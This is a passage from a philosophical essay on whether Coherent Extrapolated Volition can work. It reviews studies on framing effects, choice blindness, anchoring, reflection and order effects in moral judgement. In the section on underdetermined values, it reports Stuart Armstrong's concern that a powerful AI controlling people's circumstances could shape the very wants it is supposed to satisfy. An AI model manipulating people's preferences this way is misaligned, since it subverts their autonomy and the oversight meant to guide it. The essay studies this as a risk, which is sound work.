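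Jenke and King reject Converse's view for other reasons. Thousands of studies have found systematic patterns in survey answers, and campaigns to change people's minds mostly fail. Another test is to compare people who know a lot about politics with people who know little, since the second group should have more non-attitudes, but the results are mixed. Jenke and King's model assumes that each person has a fixed preference, so it cannot be evidence for one. They also acknowledge that stored preferences and judgements formed on the spot would produce the same instability.

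In a supplementary appendix, Jenke and King report that one person in five switched even between candidates who differed on all six attributes, including party, age and personal qualities. They conclude that near-indifference cannot explain most of the switching. That inference is doubtful, because two candidates can differ in every respect and still be about equally attractive. The appendix also suggests that a frame can push answers in one direction without changing how much people switch at random. When an earlier question suggested that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, support for one candidate moved by about 11 percentage points the first time people chose, but the number who later switched did not change significantly.

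Repeating a question more times makes it easier to tell people who answer at random from people who prefer one option. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants decided 60 such cases in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapping sides and their characteristics listed in a new order. The larger of the two experiments repeated each of the six twice per session, and its analysis included 52 participants.

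Nearly everyone agreed on three of the cases. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 5 years and had none. People gave their usual answer to these cases between 99.0% and 99.6% of the time. Three other cases divided participants. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years, supported an elderly relative and had waited longer, while the second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours. People gave their usual answer to these cases 86% to 88% of the time, although individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. Someone answering by tossing a coin twenty times would get about 59% on this measure, so most participants were much more consistent than chance.

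Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the divisive cases, participants spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice than on answers that matched it. The program prompted them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic. The closer the two patients scored under a participant's own weights, the less stable that participant's choices were.

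The weights themselves may shift from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some disagreement was inevitable because 60 choices are not many to learn from, but models of an imaginary participant who always applied one fixed rule agreed 89% of the time. The samples were small and many recruits dropped out, but the results are consistent with people holding firm views about lopsided cases and partly working out close ones afresh each time. For a close case, an AI could report that a person leans 87 to 13 towards one patient, which Yudkowsky calls spread.

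### How a label can change a choice

Repeating a question shows how much answers vary but little about where they come from. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that most people hold several conflicting considerations about a political issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the time. Query theory, developed by the psychologists Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and others, adds that a person deciding between two options asks herself a series of questions, such as why she should take the cheaper one and then why she should take the more expensive one. Recalling the first set of reasons makes the second set harder to recall, so she finds more reasons for the option she considers first, and a label can influence which option that is.

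David Hardisty, Johnson and Weber tested this on 898 Americans in three studies. Participants read about a surcharge that would pay for alternative energy or for removing carbon dioxide, and then chose between identical products with and without it. One choice was between a flight from New York to Los Angeles for $345 and the same flight for $352 with the surcharge included. Some participants read that the surcharge was a carbon tax, and others that it was a carbon offset. These are the shares who chose the dearer product:

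| Group | First study, "offset" | First study, "tax" | Second study, "offset" | Second study, "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

In the first study, the two versions also gave different justifications for the surcharge. In the second, only the label differed, and again it hardly affected Democrats but had a large effect on Republicans.

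Participants in the second study typed their thoughts as they decided, then marked which ticket each thought supported. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to start with reasons for the cheaper ticket under the tax label, but the parties did not differ significantly under the offset label. The order and balance of people's thoughts together accounted for about half of the variation in their choices.

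The third study told participants which reasons to list first. The label had its usual effect when the instructions matched the order that came naturally, but the effect disappeared when they reversed that order. This is the best evidence that the order of thoughts influences the choice. However, the main analysis left out people who had not followed their instructions, and only 46% of the Republicans told to start with reasons for paying the tax did so. Those who complied may have been less hostile to taxes to begin with. All the choices were also hypothetical.

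If query theory is right, a Republican has much the same considerations in memory under either label, and the label changes only which ones she retrieves. A defender of CEV could call this a failure of memory. An AI with a complete model of her mind could retrieve every reason on both sides, without interference, and see what she would then choose. This would be an improvement, and it seems to be part of what Yudkowsky meant by thinking faster. But it would be enough only if a complete list of reasons determines a choice. She would still have to decide how much her dislike of taxes counts against her wish for a cleaner atmosphere, and query theory does not imply that she has already settled this.

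The Democrats' steady answers could mean that they had a settled view of carbon charges, or only that neither word put them off. A label that offended them might have changed their answers just as much.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Constructed preferences can look consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

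In another experiment, people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first figure, 10 cents for one group and 50 cents for another, affected how much they asked for, and the difference between the groups persisted in later rounds. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have been less successful. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found that arbitrary numbers only weakly affected the prices people put on ordinary goods, so the gap between $16 and $56 is probably exceptional. But where the effect does occur, consistent answers are poor evidence of a settled preference. One student's prices would look sensible when viewed together. She does have a preference between the keyboard and the trackball, and an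 AI could extrapolate it, but the overall level of her prices came from her social security number. Something similar may explain the survey about communist and American reporters, if people firmly wanted one rule for both countries but had no firm view about what it should be.

People can also fail to notice that someone has changed their answer. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed 13% of these swaps immediately, and no more than 26% when the count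 included people who later claimed to have suspected something. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

The same researchers later used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012). Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had just marked.

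These experiments on "choice blindness" show that agreement after the fact is weak evidence of what someone wanted. Many participants readily agreed to the opposite of what they had said and came up with the explanation themselves. This weakens Yudkowsky's test for short-distance volitions, which relies on such agreement. The experiments do not prove that people had no preference when they chose. The two faces may have been almost equally attractive, and a person can lose track of an opinion that she really held.

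### Underdetermined values

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, generalizes from the survey about reporters. Some respondents presumably had a firm commitment to press freedom or to national security, but he thinks most held weak versions of both, and the question that came first made one of them more prominent. Armstrong calls such values "underdetermined" and considers it a mistake to ask which answer gives the real ones. He compares this to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup, presumably because Diego Maradona scored one of Argentina's goals with his hand. Everyone can agree about the goal and about who received the trophy, and there is no further fact about whether Argentina "really" won.

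In his 2018 post, Armstrong distinguishes underdefined values from contradictory ones. A person's values are contradictory when she has firm opinions that conflict, for instance when respecting someone's rights would allow more harm. They are underdefined when she has no strong opinion and her answer depends heavily on how the question is phrased. He sees no sharp line between the two, since underdefined values become contradictory as the opinions behind them get firmer.

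Armstrong worries about what a powerful AI would do with values like these. If accidental circumstances determine what people come to want, an AI that controls the circumstances can also control the wants it is supposed to satisfy. The problem grows as the world becomes less familiar, because people have no views on disputes that have not yet arisen. Someone also has to decide how to resolve the indeterminacy. Armstrong answers the question of whether drunken behavior reveals people's true values with another question, "do you want it to?", and observes that people will probably make that decision sober.

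Armstrong concludes too quickly from unstable answers that there is no fact about what the person prefers. Someone who reverses their answer may still have a settled preference that one of the answers misreports, or a preference they would discover through experience. His conclusion also requires that nothing else about the person favours one answer over the other. That is plausible for matters people have barely considered. Armstrong himself says that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least, and that they probably shift little on what they regard as their core values.

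There is good evidence for this last point. In the kidney experiment, people were about 99% consistent on the lopsided cases. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which only 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict, even though philosophers find these questions hard. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that opinions on policy looked much more stable when they averaged a person's answers to several questions on the same subject, so a single answer may vary even when the general outlook behind it is stable.

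CEV needs more than stability over time. The students in the anchoring experiment could have repeated their prices for weeks, and a Republican might refuse the carbon tax and accept the offset every time. Armstrong also points out that an arbitrary opinion can become part of someone's identity after others attack it, so a very firm commitment may have begun by accident. The origin of a commitment may not matter much for CEV, though. If a person holds to it under every description and after hearing the arguments, it is hers, and an AI can extrapolate from it.

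### Framing effects that may be rational

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational for preferences to depend on the frame. His cases involve people who know that they are considering a single act under two descriptions. He does not defend the answers people give in the classic experiments, where they usually fail to see that the two descriptions are equivalent and abandon their answers when someone points it out.

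One of these is Agamemnon, in the play by Aeschylus. His fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez finds the same structure in *Macbeth*. Macbeth would rather fulfil his duty to King Duncan, his kinsman and guest, than murder him. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution, although taking the throne means murdering Duncan. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. In a true cycle, like the pizza diner's, the person always prefers another option to the one she picks. Agamemnon's preferences form a cycle only if his two descriptions of the killing count as one option.

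Bermúdez defends these preferences by arguing that a rational person should respond to every reason that bears on a complicated decision. Different descriptions bring out different reasons, because each makes one value vivid and engages the emotions that go with it. He also argues that people always choose between outcomes seen in a certain way, never between bare outcomes. Someone who takes full account of a complicated situation may therefore value the same act differently under two descriptions, and her preferences are as reasonable as the process that led to them.

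Bermúdez applies this to the more ordinary case of self-control. A person may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefer having resisted temptation to having the drink. Having a clear head and having resisted temptation are part of the same outcome, and thinking of it as resisting temptation helps the person achieve it. He cites a 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Those who thought of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought of them as yummy and chewy.

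His article drew 27 commentaries, which he answered in *Frames and rationality* (2022). One commentary, *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), objects that the people in his examples know that both descriptions fit the same outcome, neutrally understood, so their preferences need not be limited to outcomes under a particular description. Agamemnon can consider his daughter's death with everything it involves, both the obedience and the murder, and rank it against abandoning the expedition.

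Other critics reinterpret the preferences. On their reading, Agamemnon prefers the sacrifice because of his duty to the goddess and prefers to abandon the fleet because of his duty as a father. These preferences are no more inconsistent than liking one flat for its rent and another for its light. Neither preference is his overall ranking of the two options.

The critics seem right that Agamemnon can rank the act itself. But he may not have done so, in which case an AI extrapolating his wishes would find two firm values in conflict, which Armstrong would call contradictory. Reading the two preferences as partial removes the inconsistency, but the AI still wouldn't know what Agamemnon wants it to do.

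One defence of framing effects is that people learn something from how others word things. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, showed that speakers do not choose between equivalent descriptions at random. Given two cups with water up to the middle, one that used to be full and one that used to be empty, people are more likely to treat the first as "half empty". A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the cup contained more before. Similarly, a surgeon who mentions the 90 survivors rather than the deaths may be hinting that the operation is safer than most, and a patient who feels encouraged is responding to a cue that is often reliable. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so it carries no such hint in their studies, but the participants have no reason to know that.

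Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, faults Bermúdez for giving only passing attention to whether two descriptions mean the same thing to people. Mandel had found that they do not in the disease problem. If the descriptions differ in meaning, responding to them differently doesn't show whether people are rational.

### Which effects an extrapolation should correct

The easiest effects to correct are those a person would disown if she saw both descriptions side by side, as with Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles. An extrapolation should also correct effects that arise because people take wording as a hint. The AI can tell the patient how this operation compares with others, and that nobody chose the words to reassure her. If the wording still changes her answer once she knows this, the hint was not the cause. When a person switches between answers at random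 but clearly favours one, an AI could correct for the switching without any judgement about values, by modelling her answer a thousand times to see which one she usually gives.

The carbon surcharge is a harder case. If a Republican who has considered every reason on both sides chooses the same ticket under either label, then the label had only kept her from seeing some of her reasons, and the AI should follow that fully considered choice. But she may still reject the tax and accept the offset. She may say that she objects to taxes as such and that an offset is different, even if the money goes to the same place. Her choices are inconsistent if judged only by outcomes, but she does not regard the two descriptions as the same problem, and correcting her would mean replacing her view of what matters with someone else's.

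The extrapolation should also include Agamemnon's conflict. A procedure that kept only one description of the sacrifice would reach a definite answer by discarding something he cares about. Yudkowsky would presumably call Agamemnon's volition muddled, and the AI could let Agamemnon decide. The keyboard's price is different because neither $16 nor $56 reflects anything the student values. The AI could keep her ranking of the products and ignore both figures.

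Most of these verdicts depend on what the person would accept after seeing both descriptions. Since people will accept and defend a photograph they rejected a minute earlier, the AI could not rely on a single agreement from her. It would have to ask her in several ways and check whether she gave the same answer each time.

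## Experiments on whether more thought removes framing effects

Premise 3 of the objection is that more knowledge and more thought do not reliably stop the frame from affecting people's answers. Nobody can test this on the improved people described in CEV, but researchers have given ordinary people more time, more arguments or more practice and checked whether the frame still affected their answers.

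People can become consistent without the frame losing its influence, so the results are easy to misread. Suppose 100 patients are told how many people survive an operation and 80 consent, while another 100 are told how many die and 40 consent. Everyone then hears the other description and thinks it over. If about 60 patients in each group end up consenting, the description they heard first no longer matters much. If instead every patient sticks to her first answer, each gives the same answer to both descriptions, but 80 patients still consent in one group and 40 in the other. If an AI modelled this kind of reflection, the order of the descriptions would change the answer of at least 40 patients in every 100.

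CEV therefore needs answers that agree across frames, and consistency with a first answer gives it little support. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing people who started from different frames.

### Students who reconsidered their own choices

In the most thorough of these experiments, reported in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 Cornell students made hypothetical investments for retirement. They imagined choosing at age 35 between a safe investment and a risky one. In one version, the safe investment paid $100,000 a year in retirement. The risky one led, with equal odds, to a good or a bad position at age 50, where the student chose again. In the good position, the student could take $150,000 a year or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. In the bad position, the options were $72,000 or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

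Benjamin and colleagues presented these choices in seven ways. One screen showed two plans as two-stage lotteries. Another showed only the final odds, so the plan of gambling at every opportunity appeared as a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. For one pair, 25% of students chose a particular plan when shown the stages and 43% chose it when shown only the final odds.

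The procedure had four steps:

1. Each student made 37 choices without any guidance.
2. The computer found pairs of choices that broke a rule of consistency and showed both on one screen. It asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. If the student said they were not, it asked which choice better represented her preference. She could pick either one, or change her mind and leave both as they were.
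3. If she had ranked some options in a circle, the computer invited her to put them in order. She could decline.
4. The computer repeated the second and third steps with her revised choices.

Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back and did everything again, most of them with different sums of money.

Students might change their answers only because they think the experimenter wants them to. To check, Benjamin and colleagues included pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed these 1.9% of the time, but they made conflicting pairs consistent 46% of the time. The difference is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the screen for conflicting pairs told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another question. Benjamin and colleagues later recommended replacing "but" because it hints at a mistake.

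The table gives the share of possible conflicts that occurred among the students who returned. Under each rule, a student should make the same choice in both situations described.

| Rule | First session, start | First session, end | Second session, start | Second session, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not she sees the history that led to the decision | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Whether she decides on reaching a position or in advance | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
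| Whether or not she also makes the earlier choice that could lead there | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Whether she builds a plan decision by decision or compares whole plans | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Whether a plan appears as decisions or as the lottery it produces | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| Whether a lottery appears in stages or as final odds | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
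| All six rules | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Circular rankings fell even further, from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. Some conflicts reappeared between the sessions, but students began the second session with fewer than they had at the start of the first. By the end, a third of the students had none.

The exception is the third rule, which concerns a student who must choose between $72,000 and the gamble. In one situation, she only considers what she would do in the bad position. In the other, she also makes the decision at age 35, when she could have taken a safe $100,000. In an earlier draft, Benjamin and colleagues linked the exception to regret, since someone who gave up $100,000 might see $72,000 as a loss and gamble to recover it. They tested a model of this kind, which predicted that students would gamble more after giving up the safe investment. The reconsidered choices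 did not fit this prediction, since about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Some students may really care about what they gave up, but in different ways.

Students explained 46% of their revisions by saying they had made a mistake, which fits the idea that reflection uncovers a preference they already had. For another 38%, they chose the answer "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues interpret this answer as students coming to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, the answer means that the questions changed the students' preferences, and a different set of questions might have changed them differently.

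### Consistent in each session, less so between them

Benjamin and colleagues saw that students might be making their answers more consistent without getting closer to what they really wanted. They reasoned that if reflection leads a student to her real preferences, she should arrive at similar choices in both sessions. Before reconsidering, students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1% of the time. After reconsidering, they did so 72.2% of the time, while random choices would have matched about 49% of the time. For students who faced the same sums in both sessions, the figure rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.

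This is modest evidence of convergence. Reconsidering roughly halved the conflicts within each session, but among students with the same sums, it reduced disagreement between the sessions by only about a fifth, from 27.5% of choices to 22.3%. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and some students may have changed their minds for good reasons between sessions. Still, students seem to have become consistent faster than they settled on particular answers. The comparison also doesn't separate students by which version of a choice they saw first, so it can't show how often they kept their first answer.

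Benjamin and colleagues also looked for a presentation in which students' first choices came close to their reconsidered ones. They expected the simpler presentations to do better, but the first and reconsidered choices were not close in any of them.

### Written reasons and opposing arguments

In a more direct test, each person sees only one description, so she has no earlier answer to be consistent with. If people who think harder give the same answers whichever description they see, more thought has produced agreement across frames.

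In some studies, prompting people to think more about their choice reduced or removed framing effects. According to *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), Takemura eliminated the framing effect in the disease problem by asking people to justify their choice in writing. Almashat and colleagues reduced framing effects in medical decisions by having people first list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. Benjamin and colleagues review two further studies in which people wrote down reasons. The effect disappeared in one experiment by Miller and Fagley, but it shrank without disappearing in all three experiments by Sieck and Yates.

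These results are probably the best support for CEV, because people who started from different descriptions ended up closer together. They don't show that the shared answer is right. Benjamin and colleagues point out that writing down reasons makes people worse at some tasks, including decisions that depend on feelings. Both groups might converge on whichever option is easier to defend in writing.

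In a study by LeBoeuf and Shafir, which *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility* also reviews, framing affected people who enjoy effortful thinking as much as it affected others when they saw only one description. When they saw both, they were more consistent than others, apparently because they noticed the connection between the questions and adjusted their answers to match. Consistent answers therefore don't always mean that someone is less susceptible to framing.

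In the 2018 paper's own experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, a reflective style of thinking did not reliably protect people from framing effects. Some participants chose between keeping "exactly" a third of a failing $600 investment and gambling on keeping all of it, while others read the same options described as losses. The word "exactly" prevented the ambiguity that Mandel had found in the disease problem. No measure of thinking style, including enjoyment of thinking and openness to opposing evidence, predicted whose choices would follow the frame.

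In politics, people usually hear more than one side. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, tested whether framing effects weaken when people encounter competing frames or discuss the problem with others. Some participants read a problem in one wording and answered on their own, while others also read the opposite wording before answering. The rest discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read either the same wording or different ones. The framing effects largely disappeared when people encountered the opposite wording, either directly or through the mixed groups. Discussion among people who had read the same wording reduced the effects less.

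Druckman compared people who started from different wordings, so his result shows agreement across frames and not just people sticking to their first answer. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together", provided they do so among people who see things differently. A designer would still have to decide who takes part in the imagined discussion and which descriptions they bring to it.

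Hearing arguments doesn't always lead people to settle on a rule. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against a standard rule of rational choice, under which an outcome shared by two gambles shouldn't affect the choice between them. As Benjamin and colleagues recount, people found the argument against the rule more convincing, even in a problem where most of them followed the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people select rules that would make choices for them, without presenting arguments on either side. People selected the standard rules about 85% of the time. When a rule they had selected conflicted with one of their own choices, they changed the choice in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In most of the remaining cases, they left the conflict in place.

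Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the rules did better in the second experiment because nobody presented the case against them. If so, people's opinion of a rule for correcting their preferences also depends on how the rule is presented.

### Philosophers asked to reflect

Moral philosophers have spent years doing something like the reflection that CEV imagines. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

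They told half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions had some effect, since this group took roughly twice as long over the moral dilemmas as the others.

The first test used two variants of the disease problem, one of them about a nuclear accident. Each participant saw one disaster described by the number of people saved and the other by the number who would die. For the first disaster they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description gave people saved, and 79% did when it gave deaths. Among the other participants, 43% and 83% did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that philosophical training, instructed reflection or professed expertise in framing effects reduced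 the difference.

On the second disaster, choices were closer to an even split in both wordings, as one would expect if some participants repeated the answer they had just given. This is also evidence against Mandel's explanation that the effect comes from an ambiguity in the numbers. Each description was worded the same whether it came first or second, so a difference in meaning should have affected choices equally in both positions.

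The second test shows the influence of a first answer more clearly. It used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing another person's death. In one version, the person flips a switch that diverts the boxcar towards someone on another track. In another, the person pushes a hiker in front of it. Participants rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. The share who gave both actions the same rating was 24% when they judged the switch first and 45% when they judged the push first. Having condemned the push, many apparently felt they should judge the switch just as harshly.

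Rating the two actions equally is consistent, but here the order of the questions influenced whether people did so. Reflection did not reduce this effect, but it did make people less likely overall to treat the two actions as equivalent, so the instructions to reflect were not simply too weak to affect judgements.

Specialists in ethics did no better. They rated the two actions the same in 26% of cases when the switch came first and 56% when the other action came first. These figures include a version in which the person drops someone through a trapdoor instead of pushing them. The shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue were no less affected by the order.

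Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised to find no level of expertise at which the effect weakened. They still suspect that a philosopher such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic work on the trolley problem, would not change her verdict with the order of the cases.

### Experience in markets

Plott's hypothesis predicts that people's settled preferences emerge as they practice and see how their decisions turn out, as traders do. The economist John List tested the effect of such experience at a sports card show in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He gave people one of two collectible items at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have accepted. Nearly half of the professional dealers accepted, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did.

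The dealers' choices agreed across frames. Whichever item they received, they were about equally likely to end up with either one. But they may have judged the items as goods to resell, in which case their experience taught them more about market value than about what they personally wanted.

Markets can also produce agreement by supplying a common reference point. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found evidence that people's bids in repeated auctions drift towards the prices they have just seen. The bids become more alike partly because everyone follows the same price, and a different early price could have led them to converge on a different value.

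Repetition without a market has weaker effects. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments in which people faced the same gambles over several rounds. Participants' choices usually moved closer to expected utility theory, in some cases only if they saw how the gambles turned out. Substantial departures from the theory typically remained.

### From minutes to an idealised mind

Most of the reflection in these experiments was brief. Participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on their first trolley problem, and the Cornell sessions lasted about an hour. Yudkowsky, by contrast, imagined a year of thought and decades of growing up. The Cornell students still gave some conflicting answers after eight rounds of reconsideration, but the number was falling, and Benjamin and colleagues do not know where it would have stopped falling.

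Extending the trend is risky because partial improvement can lead away from the final answer. A patient who has learned all about an operation's dangers but not its benefits knows more than before, but may be further from the decision she would make with all the facts. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they looked for reversals of direction within a session and found none, which is some reassurance about investment choices.

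A defender of CEV would find the evidence from philosophers harder to dismiss, because they had trained for years. The defender could reply that they had studied the trolley problem but not how their own verdicts shift, and that they get no feedback on a mistaken verdict, whereas a dealer loses money on a bad trade. An AI could show a modelled philosopher what she would have said if she had seen the cases in the other order. She would then know that her verdict depended on the order, but she would still have to decide which verdict to keep.

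Whether more thought removes a framing effect probably depends more on the type of question than on the amount of time. A student can check that two lotteries have the same odds, and she then usually wants to treat them alike. She has no similar way to check whether flipping the switch is as bad as pushing the hiker, because that is itself the moral question. So an hour of human thought is a reasonable guide to how an idealised mind would handle the first kind of conflict, but a poor guide to how it would handle the second. To learn more about the second kind, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different starting frames, let them reflect for months, and compare their final judgments.

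## Whether a fully informed self would give a single answer

CEV imagines a person who knows everything relevant and can think for as long as she likes. Even an experiment lasting months could not come close to creating these conditions. Nobody can observe such a person, so what she would say is a theoretical question. The objection requires that *path dependence* be possible, meaning that her answer would vary with the route her reflection took, even if every route covered the same facts and arguments.

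### The order of the arguments

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Meaning of Right* describes a person's morality as a large computation that includes her present values and the arguments that would change them if she heard them. Yudkowsky hoped that the results of these computations would mostly overlap among people with healthy brains.

A reader named Marcello saw no particular reason to expect a fully informed self to give a single answer. He argued that small accidents could send people in different directions, since even "the mood you were in upon hearing them" could influence which arguments you came to trust. Once a person trusts one argument, she may judge the next ones by it. If so, an AI could not look up a fixed list of the arguments that would sway her.

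In a simple example, someone hears two equally good arguments, one for a proposal and one against it. Her opinion starts at 0, and positive numbers mean support. The first argument she hears moves her opinion by 1, and the second moves it by only 0.6, perhaps because she has already begun to take a side. If she hears the argument in favour first, she ends at 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and supports the proposal. If she hears it second, she ends at −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and opposes it, even though she has heard every argument in both cases.

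The result depends on assuming that an argument's force varies with its place in the sequence. If both arguments moved her by the same amount, she would end at 0 in either order. In this model, the result also depends on the arguments being closely matched. Suppose the argument in favour has strength *a*, the argument against has strength *b*, and the one she hears second counts for only a fraction *r* of its strength. She ends at *a* − *rb* if she hears the argument in favour first, and at *ra* − *b* if she hears it second. Her verdict is the same in both orders only if one argument is more than 1/*r* times as strong as the other. When *r* is 0.6, that threshold is about 1.67, so an argument twice as strong as its rival wins in either order.

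Repeating the arguments need not remove the effect of their order. Suppose the two arguments alternate forever and each hearing counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. Her opinion then approaches +0.625 or −0.625, depending on which argument came first, so the gap is wider than after she hears each argument once. In a different model, old impressions fade, and each argument moves her halfway from her current opinion to the position it favours, +1 or −1. After many rounds her starting opinion no longer matters, but she swings between +1/3 and −1/3 depending on which argument she heard last, so someone would have to decide when to stop.

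A person who updated her beliefs by the rules of probability would avoid this problem, because those rules give the same final probability whatever order the evidence arrives in. A second piece of evidence can count for less than it would alone, for instance because it partly repeats the first, but the steps must add up to the same total in either order. Suppose the argument in favour moves her up by 1 and the opposing argument then moves her down by 0.6, for a total of +0.4. If she had heard the opposing argument first and moved down by 1, the argument in favour would have to move her up by 1.4. A person could also avoid the problem by withholding judgement until she had heard everything and then weighing each argument by a fixed standard.

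Probability theory works well for Fred and the diamond because the diamond is in one box or the other and the evidence bears on which. It is less clear what a moral argument is evidence of. If a person's volition is whatever reflection would lead her to want, an argument might change her values instead of informing her about them, and the rules of probability do not cover such a change. An argument can inform her only about a standard she already has, and according to premise 2, people do not always have one.

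Yudkowsky's post *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* compares a person who makes a moral mistake to a calculator that malfunctions. In the comments, someone suggested that a person has miscalculated if others could show her the error and she would then get the right result. A reader named Richard asked them to suppose that Bob could be corrected in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he then keeps whatever anyone tells him. In that case, Richard argued, there would be no fact about which conclusion was the true result of Bob's original morality. He also worried that nobody could be stubbornly wrong on this account, since the contradictions of a person who had stopped responding to argument would become part of her true morality.

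He suspected that such cases were common, and that there may always be "some schedule of information" that would lead people to radically different moral judgements. He did not show this, and "always" is probably too strong, since nobody has described an order of true facts and honest arguments that would lead most people to approve of killing for fun. There is some evidence for his view on more evenly balanced questions. The philosophers' verdicts on the trolley problem shifted with the order of the cases, although nobody followed them for years to see whether the shift would last.

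### Full-information theories and their critics

Richard recommended the philosopher Peter Railton to a reader who wanted a more rigorous treatment. Railton works in the tradition of full-information theories, where a version of Marcello's problem had come up well before 2008.

Richard Brandt gave one of the main accounts in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed testing a person's desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly brings all the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desires that survived would be rational, and her good would be what she then wanted.

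Railton's 1986 account adds a second person, a fully informed version of the self, and defines a person's good as what this informed self would want the uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. This account avoids a difficulty in simpler theories, because an informed Lonnie has no use for medical advice himself but can still want the sick Lonnie to take it.

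In 1988, J. David Velleman criticized Brandt's requirement that information be ideally vivid. Facts affect a person only through some representation of them, and the same fact can be represented in words, pictures or figures. Someone deciding whether to work in a war zone could study a table of casualties, look at photographs, or listen to a nurse who enjoyed her time there. Each could be accurate and vivid, yet leave the person with a different wish. Brandt's requirement doesn't specify which presentation is ideal. He could require the person to take in all of them, but he would then have to specify the order and the time spent on each.

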